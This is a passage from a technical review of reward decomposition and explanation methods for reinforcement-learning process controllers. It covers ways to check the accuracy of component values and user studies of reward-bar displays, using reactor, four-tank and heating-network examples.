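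### Training on the plant's own objectives

The most thorough remedy is to replace the shaped reward with plant objectives, such as energy, off-spec product, tonnes made and minutes outside limits, each with a chosen weight. The RDX is then in the operator's terms, and dividing a bar by its objective's weight gives a discounted amount of energy or product.

Without the shaping, training may take much longer or fail. Engineers can keep potential-based shaping, which cancels out of any comparison of two moves. They must also test the new controller from the beginning. Redesign doesn't explain the old controller's moves, so it doesn't help someone investigating a past event.

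The weights remain a matter of judgment because a minute above the temperature limit has no price, unlike electricity and product. Trying different weights on the existing controller's component values can't settle the choice, since those values describe only its present policy.

The original five-objective reactor, with its 20-second steps and discount factor of 0.9, shows how this can mislead. Suppose it can run at full feed, drawing 120 kW and making 14 kg per step, or at reduced feed, drawing 40 kW and making 8 kg. Each switch between them costs 1 in abrupt moves, and the other components don't change. The reactor is now at full feed:

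| Course of action | Energy, unweighted | Throughput, weighted | Abrupt moves, weighted | Total with energy weight 0.5 | Total with energy weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at full feed | −12.0 | +14.0 | 0 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Reduce for one step, then return | −11.2 | +13.4 | −1.9 | 5.9 | 0.3 |
| Reduce and stay there | −4.0 | +8.0 | −1.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |

The controller learned with an energy weight of 0.5, so it stays at full feed, and if something reduced the feed, it would return to full feed at the next step. Its component values therefore cover only the first two rows. When the engineer doubles the energy weight, staying at full feed still beats the single-step reduction, by 2.0 to 0.3. The engineer would conclude that the controller would stay at full feed with a lower score. But a controller retrained on the new weight would choose the third row, cutting energy use by two-thirds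 and production by 43 percent. The engineer could not have predicted this change from the old values.

### When similar scores hide different behaviour

Engineers can train many controllers with different weights and choose among them by their results, instead of fixing the weights in advance. But two controllers can score almost the same on every objective and still behave very differently, a weakness that Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026) examined in *Objective-Behavior Alignment*.

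Their method records 50 runs of each policy. A neural network compresses each run into three numbers, so that runs with similar patterns of states and moves get similar numbers, and the software averages these for each policy. It then compares how far apart neighbouring policies are in objective values and in behaviour. Pairs with similar objective values but very different behaviour are worth inspecting.

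Mone and colleagues first built a small game in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time to reach it. Treasures lay on both sides of the start, so policies with similar scores could go in opposite directions. Two measures of whether policies close in score were also close in behaviour were about 0.5 for this game, where 1 is a perfect match. They were 0.99 and 1.00 for a version with all the treasures along one curve.

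The left-right game was designed to produce this mismatch, so the results on simulated robots are more informative. For the robots, the scores were mostly a good guide to behaviour. A running robot got 0.99 on both measures and a hopping robot about 0.95. But there were exceptions among the 160 hopping policies. One policy lunged forward with large, abrupt actions, while its neighbour stayed more upright and moved smoothly. The difference was clear on video, yet the two policies had similar scores, even though one of the three objectives was the cost of the robot's actions.

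Two reactor controllers could differ in the same way. Both might use 200 kWh an hour and spoil the same amount of product, while one holds the jacket temperature steady and the other lets it swing. Reward bars for energy, quality and throughput would look much the same for both. Someone would have to notice the swings, decide whether they matter, and add a forecast or an objective for them. Mone and colleagues leave that decision to people, because the method has no information about what the plant's owner cares about. The comparison takes little computing, as the compressing network trained on a laptop, but the engineers first need a set of trained policies.

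In *TREX*, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) try to connect patterns of behaviour to the objectives they serve. They start with a controller that takes the weighting of the objectives as an input, and record 25 runs at each weighting. They cut the runs into 20-step pieces and group similar pieces into clusters. They then train one imitation of the controller on all the pieces, and others that each leave out one cluster. If leaving out a cluster improves performance on one objective and worsens it on another, the behaviour in that cluster was probably part of the trade-off.

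The clearest result came from a running robot with equal weights on speed and energy saving. Leaving out one cluster raised the speed score by 34 percent and lowered the energy-saving score by 15 percent. On video, that cluster consisted of small, slow hops. Leaving out another cluster, with longer strides, lowered the speed score by 29 percent and raised energy saving by 11 percent. (The paper's discussion section states the first result the wrong way round, but its table and its description of the hops agree.)

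For a plant, this could reveal the purpose of behaviour that lasts many steps, such as cooling the reactor before every feed increase, which an RDX for a single move would miss. The evidence is still limited. When speed had three-quarters of the weight for the same robot, leaving out any one cluster changed the scores by less than 5 percent. For a four-legged robot, scores on both objectives sometimes fell together, which could mean that the behaviour served both or that the imitation had too little data. The tables also give only one score for each imitation, with no measure of how much it would vary if training were repeated.

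The explanations also describe imitations of the controller, which didn't always match it closely. With equal weights, the full imitation of a swimming robot's controller scored 100 for speed, compared with 130 for the original. Each cluster needs another round of training, and someone must then run every imitation to measure its scores. For a real reactor, engineers would need a simulator that stays reliable when they have deliberately removed part of the controller's behaviour.

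## How can component values be checked for accuracy?

A controller can perform perfectly while its explanations are wrong, because it chooses moves by the sum of the component values alone. Let $\hat Q_i$ be the critic's estimate for component *i* and $e_i$ the error in it, so that $\hat Q_i=Q_i^\pi+e_i$. Then

$$\sum_i w_i\hat Q_i(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)+\sum_i w_ie_i(s,a)$$

If the weighted errors add up to zero, the composite value is exactly right, however large the separate errors are. Take the cooled reactor's choice between raising the coolant flow by 10 points and holding it. Suppose the critic underestimates both the extra energy and the benefit for the temperature limit by 4:

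| Component | True difference | Critic's difference |
|---|---|---|
| Energy cost | −6 | −2 |
| Off-spec product | +6 | +6 |
| Throughput | +2 | +2 |
| Temperature limit | +9 | +5 |
| Abrupt moves | −1 | −1 |
| Total | +10 | +10 |

The controller raises the flow whether it uses the true values or the critic's. With the true values, the minimal sufficient explanation sets the temperature limit against energy. With the critic's values, it sets off-spec product against energy, so an operator might call the laboratory instead of checking the thermocouple, which is what's needed. Good results in operation are therefore weak evidence that the bars are right.

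If the critic gets a component wrong by the same amount for both moves, the error cancels out of the RDX and does no harm. Chen, Wang and Li (2026), in *Counterfactual Quotient Models*, build on this by training a model only on the differences between moves, so anything common to all the moves cancels before training. On four simulated control tasks with added disturbances that no move could affect, their model ranked moves better than models trained to predict whole futures.

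Differences between moves are small compared with the values themselves, though, and shrink when the controller acts more often. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) explains that Q-values stop depending on the move as the control step approaches zero, and *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the gap between moves as roughly proportional to the step. If the reactor's controller acted every 2 seconds instead of every 20, with the same horizon in seconds and rewards scaled to the shorter step, the limit's advantage of 9 would fall to about 0.9. An error of 0.5 would hardly matter at 20 seconds but would be more than half of the advantage at 2 seconds. To fix this, the 2019 paper has the critic learn the difference divided by the step length.

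### Values that cannot be right

Some component values are impossible under the reward formula, so engineers can spot them as errors without running a test. Juozapaitis and colleagues found very large positive values in the HRA version of their Lunar Lander controller for components they expected always to be negative, such as the speed penalty. They traced the problem to Adam, a common optimiser that adapts the size of each correction. Early in training, Adam pushed some values slightly above zero. Each correction builds on the critic's own estimate for the next state, so the small error entered later targets and grew. HRA probably made this worse, because it tends to pick the most inflated estimate for each component.

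The reward code is worth checking first to confirm the expected sign. In the standard Lunar Lander, for example, the speed term rewards slowing down, so its value can be positive, but Juozapaitis and colleagues modified the simulator and describe their speed term as purely negative.

The crash penalty is a clearer case, because it can never be positive. In the Lunar Lander controller of MacGlashan and colleagues, the crash value tended to oscillate around zero once the craft had learned to land. They fixed this in two ways. They capped the target for each correction at zero:

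$$y_{\text{crash}}=\min\big(0,\;r_{\text{crash}}+\gamma\,Q_{\text{crash}}(s',a')\big)$$

They also added a training penalty whenever the estimate itself was positive. The crash values then stayed negative, and the controller performed as well as before. The oscillation was strongest when the memory held only 20,000 past steps instead of the usual million, perhaps because a craft that lands reliably soon fills a small memory with flights without crashes. A plant controller that learns to stay within a limit could lose its examples of violations in the same way.

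A sign constraint makes a value plausible but not necessarily accurate. A crash value of −0.1 satisfies the constraint even if the true value is −5. If the true value is zero and the estimates err in both directions, removing only the positive errors leaves an average slightly below zero, which an operator would read as a small risk. Engineers should log how often the constraint corrects a value, since frequent corrections are a sign of estimation errors that the display no longer shows.

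Engineers can also enforce bounds on each component's value. If a component's reward at each step lies between *l* and *u*, its value must lie between *l*/(1 − γ) and *u*/(1 − γ). If the reactor's pump and chiller can draw at most 250 kW, the weighted energy value must be between −12.5 and 0.

### The missing timer

MacGlashan and colleagues found another error by comparing each forecast with the reward the craft later received. Most components matched well, but the landing forecast stayed flat at the end of the flight while the true value kept rising. The simulator waits many steps after touchdown before it gives the landing reward. During the wait, the true value rises by about 1 percent per step because the discount factor is 0.99 and the reward is getting closer. Nothing in the state changes while the craft sits still, so the critic must keep giving the same forecast.

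They added a timer that counts the steps since the craft stopped moving. To measure its effect, they trained two new predictors on 2,000 recorded flights, one with the timer and one without, and tested both on 200 successful landings. Over the last 25 steps, the timer reduced the root-mean-square error from 5.61 to 1.05 and raised the correlation with the true return from 0.52 to 0.996. The original controller had landed successfully without the timer, since few control decisions remain once the craft is at rest on the pad.

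Plants have many elapsed times that can be missing from a controller's state, such as the time since someone sent a sample to the laboratory. The heating network in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* has two combined heat and power units with a minimum runtime of three hours, and its controller's state includes how long each has been running. Stored heat is harder to measure on that network. Each tank has three temperature sensors, but the water is strongly layered, so two tanks with the same readings can hold different amounts of heat. A forecast of operating cost then has to average over the possible amounts, and more training can't remove the resulting error.

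### Why a low training error is weak evidence

The training software already measures how far each estimate is from the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. This gap, averaged over possible next states, is the *Bellman error*, and it would be convenient if a small one meant accurate values. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, show that it doesn't. Writing Δ for the error in a value and ε for the Bellman error,

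$$\epsilon(s,a)=\Delta(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(s',a')\big]$$

If the reactor's temperature-limit value is 5 too low in every state, the Bellman error is only 0.5 at a discount factor of 0.9, because it compares each state's value with a target computed from the next state's value, which is also too low.

An error that is the same everywhere wouldn't affect the RDX. But suppose the limit value is 5 too low only above 94 °C, and the reactor is just below that temperature. Holding the flow would take it above 94 °C, and raising the flow would not. The RDX would then overstate raising the flow's advantage on the limit component by 4.5, even though the Bellman error for both moves would be zero. The full error of 5 would appear only on steps that leave the hot region. If the data contain no such steps, the training software would not detect the problem.

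Fujimoto and colleagues prove that when relevant steps are missing from the data, infinitely many wrong value functions have a Bellman error of exactly zero on the remaining steps. The Bellman error can also be unreliable when data is plentiful. With a million steps recorded under the policy itself, critics trained to minimise the Bellman error directly had the lowest Bellman error but predicted returns less accurately than critics trained by the usual repeated corrections.

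### Why the comparison move is the weak point

If the critic overestimates a move, the controller tries it during training, gets less reward than expected, and corrects the estimate. But if the critic underestimates a move, the controller avoids it and may never collect the data that would correct the mistake. Errors about rejected moves therefore tend to last, and they tend to exaggerate the chosen move's advantage.

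Deliberate pessimism can add to this. SAC-D takes its values from the critic with the lower total, which probably penalises rarely tried moves most, because the critics have the least data on them. *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which too much pessimism ranks a move with a true return of 1 above a move with a true return of 2. A critic trained on fixed records can err in the opposite direction, because nobody tries the moves it overestimates. In *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the method whose moves had the highest Q-values also strayed farthest from the recorded data, and its moves did not perform well.

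The most direct recent evidence comes from *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026), which replays saved moments of a simulated wildfire with and without an agent's firefighting action and compares the difference in return with the critic's estimate of it. At all fourteen training checkpoints examined, the critic's estimates were less accurate than assuming the action made no difference. At one moment, every action gave the same return in sixteen replays, but the critic still assigned credit. These critics predicted total return rather than components, and they were tested on wildfires rather than chemical plants. But an RDX subtracts one critic estimate from another in much the same way, so it could have the same problem.

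The estimates are likely to be worst when an operator has to take over, because that usually happens in conditions where the controller has rarely operated. On the heating network, fixed rules take control when the buffer tank leaves its permitted temperature range, so the operating records contain none of the learned controller's own actions outside that range. Similarly, suppose the cooled reactor's critic learned from 400,000 steps, of which 30 were above 97 °C, and the controller held the flow in none of those 30. At 98 °C, the display would still show five bars comparing "raise" with "hold", even though the "hold" values would be guesses.

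Disagreement between critics is a useful warning, but *CARE-VI* (2026) notes that it cannot reveal an error that both critics share. Critics that learned from the same records may well extrapolate in the same way, so their agreement doesn't prove that a value is accurate. Engineers can also measure how far the present state and the comparison move are from the nearest example in the training data, much as the work on flow policies did for moves. Beyond some distance, the display should replace the bars with "no similar case in training". *EXPOSURE* (2026) explains which observations reduce a controller's uncertainty. It checked those explanations against exact ones, but did so in tic-tac-toe and Minesweeper, where exact answers are possible.

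### Comparing forecasts with logs

The easiest test uses records from the running plant. For each logged step, an engineer adds up the discounted rewards that each component earned over the cooled reactor's next 44 steps, which carry nearly all the weight, and compares the sums with the critic's forecasts. Chance affects every outcome, so even a perfect forecast will miss most of them, and it is better to group similar forecasts and compare averages. If the steps with an off-spec forecast near −4 went on to average −4.1, those forecasts are accurate on average, but if they averaged −7, the forecasts are too optimistic.

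The periods that follow neighbouring steps mostly overlap, so there are fewer independent samples than steps. Ten hours of operation contain 1,800 steps but only about 40 non-overlapping windows of 44 steps. The forecasts of Ruggeri and colleagues are quicker to check because they divide each component by time step, so an engineer can test the forecast for the first minute after one minute.

Each component needs its own comparison. The heating-network controller achieved an energy efficiency of about 72 percent both in simulation and on the real network, but its deviation from the target supply temperature rose from 0.9 K in simulation to 3.5 K on the real network. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the simulated test lasted 90 days and the real one lasted three, with different starting conditions. Even so, an engineer who checked only efficiency would have missed the larger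 temperature deviation.

Logs contain only the moves that were made, so they can't be used to check the value of a rejected move. Operator overrides provide results for a few moves the controller rejected, but operators often override because they know something that isn't in the state, such as a planned change of feed. The results may then differ from what the same move would do on an ordinary day.

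### Forcing the comparison move in a simulator

Engineers can test the RDX itself with the same paired simulations used to explain a finished controller without component values. They compare the average difference for each component between the paired runs with the critic's estimate of that difference. Both runs must start from the same complete simulator state, including timers and the controller's memory. They should also receive the same random feed quality, steam demand and sensor noise, as in the experiments of Chen and colleagues.

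Those experiments also force the later moves to be identical, which works there because the later moves are random and don't depend on the state. A plant controller would react differently after each first move, and the RDX includes those reactions, so the test has to let the controller react.

Sharing the random draws removes luck unrelated to the move. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) proves that pairing makes a comparison more precise when the two outcomes tend to rise and fall together. In the wildfire benchmark, giving the two replays independent draws made the variance 934 times larger. With independent draws, nearly half of the estimates were negative, compared with none under shared draws.

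The pairing can fail if the software hands out random numbers in order. If one move triggers an extra pump start that uses up a number, every later draw in that copy shifts by one place. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) describes how to prevent this by attaching each draw to a named event, such as "feed quality at step 30". It also gives an example where pairing does not reduce variance, so the effect is worth measuring.

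### How many runs are enough?

Suppose the paired differences for one component have a standard deviation of 10, and the engineer wants a 95 percent interval of plus or minus 2. The number of pairs needed is

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\times10}{2}\right)^2\approx96$$

Narrowing the interval from plus or minus 2 to plus or minus 1 would take four times as many pairs. The difference within a pair could have a standard deviation of 10 even if single runs have a standard deviation of 50, provided the two runs have a correlation of 0.98. If the runs were independent, the standard deviation of the difference would be about 71, and an interval of plus or minus 2 would take about 4,800 pairs.

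With 96 pairs, the engineer could confirm that the temperature limit's advantage is close to 9 but might not be able to tell whether throughput's advantage of 2 is real. The 95 percent confidence level also applies to only one component at a time. To be 95 percent confident of all five at once, the engineer could use a 99 percent interval for each, which takes about 166 pairs.

The formula is unreliable for rare events. Suppose that holding the flow leads to a shutdown penalty of 1,000 in one run out of 200. This should lower the average by 5, but there is a 62 percent chance that 96 runs will contain no shutdown. The measured penalty and its standard deviation would then both be zero, and the interval would have zero width, as if the estimate were exact. Ninety-six runs without a shutdown show only that the chance of a shutdown is probably below about 3 percent, which still allows an average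 penalty of 30.

Checking many situations takes a lot of computing. *Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) checked its critics on simulated robots against 2,048 runs for each of 256 combinations of state and move. It drew those combinations from the memory of past steps, so the test covered only moves that training had tried. Engineers checking explanations should also include the alternatives that operators are likely to ask about.

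Checking component values against a simulator shows only how accurate they are for the simulated plant. If the critic was trained in that simulator, close agreement means that it learned the simulator well, including its errors. For explanations that come from simulator runs, like those of Kim and colleagues, the test would compare the simulator with itself. Validating the simulator on past operation may not be enough. The heating network's simulator was within 6 percent of measured electricity and 5 percent of measured gas over two days. Under the old rule-based controller, the simulated and real supply deviations were both 1.1 K. But under the learned controller, which ran the plant differently, the real deviation was almost four times the simulated one.

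### Removing a component and retraining

Engineers can also use the ideal, though slower, measure of a component's influence: they retrain the controller without that component and check whether the new controller makes a different move in the same recorded state.

Retraining one controller without the component isn't enough, because results vary between training runs. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained 100 controllers on each of 59 simulated tasks with each of two common algorithms, changing only the random seed. On one pendulum task, 30 percent of the PPO runs failed. Engineers therefore need several controllers trained with the full reward and several trained without the component. Suppose ten controllers trained with the full reward choose flows between 46 and 51 percent, and ten trained without the energy component choose flows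 between 55 and 62 percent. The energy component probably explains the difference. If the ranges overlapped heavily, a change in one retrained controller would be very weak evidence of the component's effect. It is safer to compare the full ranges than averages and standard deviations, because Tanaka and Mahmood found that performance was often skewed or fell into two separate groups.

An unchanged move doesn't prove that the bar was wrong, because another component may favour the same move, as off-spec product does in the reactor. A changed move isn't conclusive either, because the retrained controller follows a different policy after the first move, which may favour that move for a reason that didn't apply to the original controller.

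### When the plant changes

A critic that passes every test can become inaccurate later. *First Experimental Demonstration of Reinforcement Learning-Based Tuning* (2025) reports that beam losses on a cyclotron at the Paul Scherrer Institute rose gradually overnight under a trained controller, although no safety interlock tripped. About 30 minutes of retraining the next day brought the losses back to near zero. A frozen critic would have kept forecasting low losses while the real ones rose. Comparing forecasts with recent logs would reveal this drift, so engineers should keep running that test after the controller goes into service.

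Industrial plants also change in larger steps, such as a new heat exchanger or a new electricity tariff. A new tariff immediately makes a forecast in euros wrong, but a forecast in kilowatt-hours stays correct as long as the policy and the plant don't change. A new heat exchanger could affect every component, and engineers would have to recalibrate the simulator before trusting another forced comparison. If they also retrain the controller, its component values describe a new policy, and the earlier test results no longer apply.

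## What have tests on simulated plants and with people shown?

Explanations of this kind have been tested on simulated plants and with people, but no test has yet combined the two. Kim and colleagues explained a controller on a simulated process but didn't test the explanations with operators. Other researchers have tested reward bars, which are bar charts of component values, on several hundred people who were trying to understand games, simulated driving or a web service.

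### What the four-tank test measured

The four-tank controller sets the voltages of two pumps to keep the levels in the two lower tanks at their set-points. Kim and colleagues trained it for a million steps with the SAC algorithm, using this reward:

$$r=-\big[100\,e_1^2+100\,e_2^2+\lVert\Delta u\rVert^2\big]$$

Here $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the scaled level errors and Δu is the scaled change in the two voltages. The reward penalizes a level error of 0.1 as much as a voltage change of 1, so the last term is minor. This is about the easiest industrial reward to split, because it is a sum of three terms with no priorities or progress bonuses, and each term measures what its name suggests.

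A user types a question, and a language model chooses an explanation tool and its settings. If the question is about objectives, a second model rewrites the reward code so that it returns three named numbers instead of one. The simulator then runs the policy forward from the current state, and a third model describes the resulting chart in a short paragraph. Two more models check generated code and suggest fixes.

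A question about the controller's aims at 4,000 seconds led to the finding that it worked on the second tank before balancing both. The system's evidence was the large penalty for the second tank just after the move.

That evidence is weaker than it looks. The set-points changed every 800 seconds, so one change fell at exactly 4,000 seconds. Water levels can't change instantly, so any controller would have had a large penalty just after a big change. The chart shows that the second tank's error fell fastest, but to show that the controller prioritized this tank, the system would have to compare the controller's moves with alternatives, such as leaving both voltages unchanged.

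Kim and colleagues measured how well the language model chose between tools by writing 90 questions and running each test ten times. GPT-4.1 picked the right type of explanation 96.6 percent of the time when it had only descriptions of the tools, and 97.5 percent when it also had a few worked examples. The smallest model they tried scored 85.0 and 88.7 percent. Most mistakes came from requests such as "keep the same action", which more than one tool could have handled. GPT-4.1 always extracted the right settings from the question.

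In another test, the system tried to write ten alternative rule-based controllers, with up to ten attempts at each. The test was repeated seven times. The model that suggests repairs reduced both attempts and failures.

The 97 percent figure measures how often the system chose the right tool, not how often its explanation was correct. Kim and colleagues assessed the explanations only by reading them and looking at the charts, and an error in their code for input attribution suggests that this isn't enough. They corrected the error after drawing their original charts, which had evidently looked plausible. The correction changed the charts slightly but not the main conclusions.

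In the test, opposite pump moves reduced the inverse response in the first tank but worsened it in the second. The sample answer in the paper's supplement says only that the opposite moves amplify the problem and destabilise both tanks. An operator would conclude that the idea had failed completely, when it had achieved its purpose in the first tank but done too much harm in the second.

Software could check part of this automatically by adding up the three rewritten components at thousands of recorded steps and comparing each sum with the original reward. This would catch a missing term or a wrong weight, but not two swapped labels.

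### How rare plant applications are

The four-tank study is the clearest published case of reward decomposition on a process plant. Other cases in process, energy or water systems seem to be very rare, although there is much research on explaining learned controllers in general. Saulières (2026), another survey called *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, covers more than 250 papers.

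Studies of plants more often explain a controller's move by its inputs than by its objectives. The compressed-air study did so even though its reward would have split neatly into energy, pressure and switching. Kim and colleagues also cite work that uses input attribution for emergency control of power systems. One likely reason is that input attribution needs little more than the trained policy and some data, while reward decomposition needs a record of each reward component and either a suitable critic or a simulator.

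Splitting the reward also isn't always worth the effort. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) explains a controller that moves bicycles between five stations of a simulated bike-sharing scheme. Its reward has two penalties, 100 times the bike shortage and 0.01 for each bike moved. The controller can move at most ten bikes per step, so the penalty for moving them never exceeds 0.1 per step. A reward bar for almost any move would show shortage as the main factor, which the scheme's staff already know.

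Gajcin and colleagues instead look for a similar state in which the controller would have made a different move. Such an explanation could show, for example, that with more bikes at one station the controller would have sent its bikes elsewhere. Three of their four methods search states the controller could reach, and averaged 35 to 191 seconds per explanation. The fourth used a network that trained for many hours and then produced each explanation in under a millisecond. However, 18 percent of its states were physically impossible, such as a station holding more bikes than it has room for.

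### Do reward bars help people understand a controller?

The most detailed user study is still an early one, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019). It tested 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. They watched a learned agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, the agent had to attack one of four quadrants of a map. Its reward had six components, for damaging or destroying enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities.

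One group saw only the game and the score. A second group also saw saliency maps of the agent's inputs. A third saw reward bars for every possible attack, up to 24 bars at a time, and a fourth saw both the maps and the bars. At the end, everyone wrote a description of how the agent made its decisions. The researchers marked these against four basic ideas, with small adjustments for extra insights and errors.

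People who had seen bars, either alone or with maps, wrote better descriptions than people who hadn't seen bars (p = 0.012). If the bars had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in 80. But only the group that saw both bars and maps did significantly better than the group that saw no explanation (p = 0.005), so the evidence for bars on their own is weaker than the combined result suggests.

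The descriptions also show what each kind of explanation helped people notice:

| What participants mentioned | People who mentioned it | Which explanation most of them had seen |
|---|---|---|
| The agent maximises its score | 46 | 36 had seen bars |
| It cares about future score | 13 | 9 had seen bars |
| It expects penalties that it shouldn't | 8 | all 8 had seen bars |
| It behaves differently when close to destruction | 15 | 10 had seen maps |

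In the third row, the agent's component values predicted heavy penalties for hitting allies even when it attacked an enemy. The agent had learned with SARSA, so its values included the effects of random attacks it made during training. In play, it attacked allies only when it had no other choice, so watching it would not have revealed that it overestimated these penalties.

The bars made this fault visible, but only eight of the roughly 60 people who saw them mentioned it. A plant controller with the same fault might show a large temperature penalty for safe moves. It would be unwise to rely on an operator to notice the fault unprompted, especially since engineers can find it by comparing the forecasts with the plant's logs.

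In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) ran two online studies to test whether people could tell which objectives an agent valued most. After screening, 127 people judged agents driving on a simulated motorway and 159 judged agents playing Ms. Pac-Man. The agents had learned from differently weighted rewards. For instance, one driving agent got the largest reward for speeding up and another for keeping to the right-hand lane.

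Half of the groups saw reward bars beside still images, and the others saw short videos without bars. The researchers also varied which moments they showed. Some groups saw a *policy summary*, a selection of moments when the choice of move mattered most, and others saw moments picked at random.

Bars improved people's judgments in both studies, with p-values of 0.014 to 0.018 for driving and below 0.001 for Ms. Pac-Man. Policy summaries without bars helped only in Ms. Pac-Man, and adding summaries to bars did not significantly improve judgments overall in either study. Summaries may have helped when two objectives were close in importance. For a driver that earned 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, people shown bars and a summary were right 55 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for people shown bars and random moments, but the uncertainty ranges overlap.

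The Ms. Pac-Man result is weaker evidence than you would expect from its p-value. Septon and colleagues judged answers against both the agents' behaviour and their Q-values, which are what the bars display, so the test partly measured whether people could read a bar chart. The test with the driving agents was better because the researchers set the priorities directly through the rewards. Even there, they acknowledge that bars may have suited the task unusually well, since a question about priorities is close to what a reward bar shows.

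The agents in the user study also learned by the hybrid reward architecture, whose component values can poorly predict what the whole controller will do. People who saw these values were still better at judging the agents. A display can raise scores in a user study even if its predictions are wrong, so engineers need to check the component values separately.

### Can people predict moves and answer questions about them?

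Anderson and colleagues also asked participants to predict each of the 14 attacks before they saw the agent's choice and the explanation for it. No group improved over time, and accuracy depended mostly on the situation. At two decisions, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and no group did better than guessing. At one of these, everyone who had seen only bars was wrong. They apparently needed the saliency maps to see how much attention the agent paid to its own health.

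At three other decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with none did best. Some people who saw both explanations tried to account for everything they had seen, while people without explanations used a simple rule that happened to work, such as "attack the weakest enemy". Bars may have helped at a decision where the agent attacked an enemy fort instead of saving a friend. Most people got this decision wrong, but about two-thirds of those who got it right had seen bars.

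This was a demanding test, because participants had to apply what they learned from earlier bars to a new situation. An operator who questions a move would see the bars for that move, which should be easier to use. But a shift supervisor who leaves the controller running overnight has to predict what it will do, and this study gives little reason to think bars help with that.

The operator's situation is more like that of a software engineer using a dashboard. *Explaining Online Reinforcement Learning Decisions of Self-Adaptive Systems* (Feit, Metzger and Pohl, 2022) introduced one called XRL-DINE, which explains controllers that adjust software while it runs. It displays component values and highlights important moments, such as when the controller's choice of action is uncertain.

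One example is a web service whose controller can add or remove servers, or turn down a dimmer setting, which gives up revenue to keep users satisfied when traffic is heavy. Its reward covers user satisfaction, revenue and running costs. After one surge in traffic, the controller changed nothing, though adding a server scored almost as well. User satisfaction had the tallest bar, but doing nothing came out ahead only once the small difference in running costs was included. An engineer who looked only at the tallest bar could easily adjust the wrong weight.

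One of the dashboard's views makes this mistake more likely. For each component, it subtracts the value of that component's worst move, so that all the bars are positive. Suppose the cooled reactor's temperature-limit value is −1 for raising the coolant flow, −10 for holding it and −60 for shutting it off. The bars would be 59 for raising and 50 for holding. The temperature limit would probably have the tallest bar for every sensible move, although it contributes only 9 to the choice between raising and holding. The dashboard also displays the original values, so an engineer can still subtract one move's values from another's.

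In *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems*, Metzger, Laufer and colleagues (2023) gave the dashboard to 54 software engineers, most of them students or researchers. The participants answered eight single-choice questions about why the controller had acted, how certain it was and which goal it was pursuing. They didn't know the reward formula, so they had to work out the goals from the dashboard. On average they got 76 percent right, ranging from 61 to 94 percent on individual questions.

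The study had no control group, because Metzger and colleagues thought that people without the dashboard could only guess. They may be right, but without a comparison we can't tell how much of the 76 percent came from guessing or general knowledge of web servers. Some participants may also have misunderstood the set-up, since only 22 of the 54 answered all the comprehension checks correctly, and the main result includes everyone. In the journal version, Metzger, Laufer and colleagues (2024) used a stronger design. They split 73 engineers into a group with the dashboard and a group without it, compared the groups' answers, and examined how confident people were in them.

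### How much time do explanations take?

The participants in these studies had far more time than many operators would. Anderson and colleagues allowed 12 minutes for the first decision and 8 for each later one, and some people still ran out of time. The group with both explanations did so 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. At every decision, showing both explanations also added more time than the sum of what bars and maps each added alone. Apparently people were trying to reconcile the two explanations as well as read them.

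The software engineers were faster, averaging 77 seconds per question, though two of the questions took about two minutes. The cooled reactor's controller moves every 20 seconds, so it would make almost four moves while an operator spent 77 seconds on a question. A controller that changes a set-point every 15 minutes would leave plenty of time. The current evidence therefore supports using the explanations with slow controllers, in training sessions and in reviews of past events more than in the first minutes of an upset.

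A shorter explanation might work during an upset. One candidate is the minimal sufficient explanation, which gives just enough advantages to outweigh a move's disadvantages, but none of these studies tested it. Another option is to explain fewer moves. At four of the 14 decisions in the strategy game, at least three-quarters of the people given no explanation predicted the agent's attack correctly. Anderson and colleagues suggest offering explanations on demand. In XRL-DINE, engineers can set thresholds for which moments to flag. Using data from 62,000 steps, Metzger and colleagues found that adjusting one threshold could change the share of flagged moments from almost none to all.

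Asking operators whether they like a display is a poor way to find out if it works. In the driving study, Septon and colleagues found that people who saw the bars judged the agents more accurately than people who didn't, but were no more confident or satisfied. Operators might also be pleased with a display that taught them nothing.

Experts might benefit more or less than these participants. Someone who has run a reactor for ten years would probably spot an absurd bar for energy sooner than a student would. But they might have less use for a bar showing that temperature matters, and might ask for kilowatt-hours and tonnes instead of units of reward.

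### A suitable test in a control room

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that could serve as a model. In it, 47 graduate students of chemical engineering ran a simulated formaldehyde plant through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes each. In one, automatic pressure control failed in a methanol tank. In another, the main nitrogen supply failed. In the third, temperature control failed, and the students had to handle a flood of alarms while keeping the reactor from overheating.

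All the students had written procedures on screen, and about half also had a suggestion box that showed the likely root cause and a shortened procedure. When the procedure required a manual adjustment, a learned controller could supply the exact value to set. The researchers recorded how quickly students reacted and recovered the plant, how accurately they followed the procedures, and what happened to the plant. They also tracked students' eye movements and pulse, and used questionnaires to measure workload and *situational awareness*, the understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next.

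On average, students with suggestions reacted and recovered faster, acted more accurately and reported less workload. But the consequences for the plant were nearly the same for both groups, and their situational awareness appeared to be lower than that of students without suggestions. The groups were small, so some of these differences could be due to chance. During the flood of alarms, the students with suggestions became less accurate and found the exact values harder to follow.

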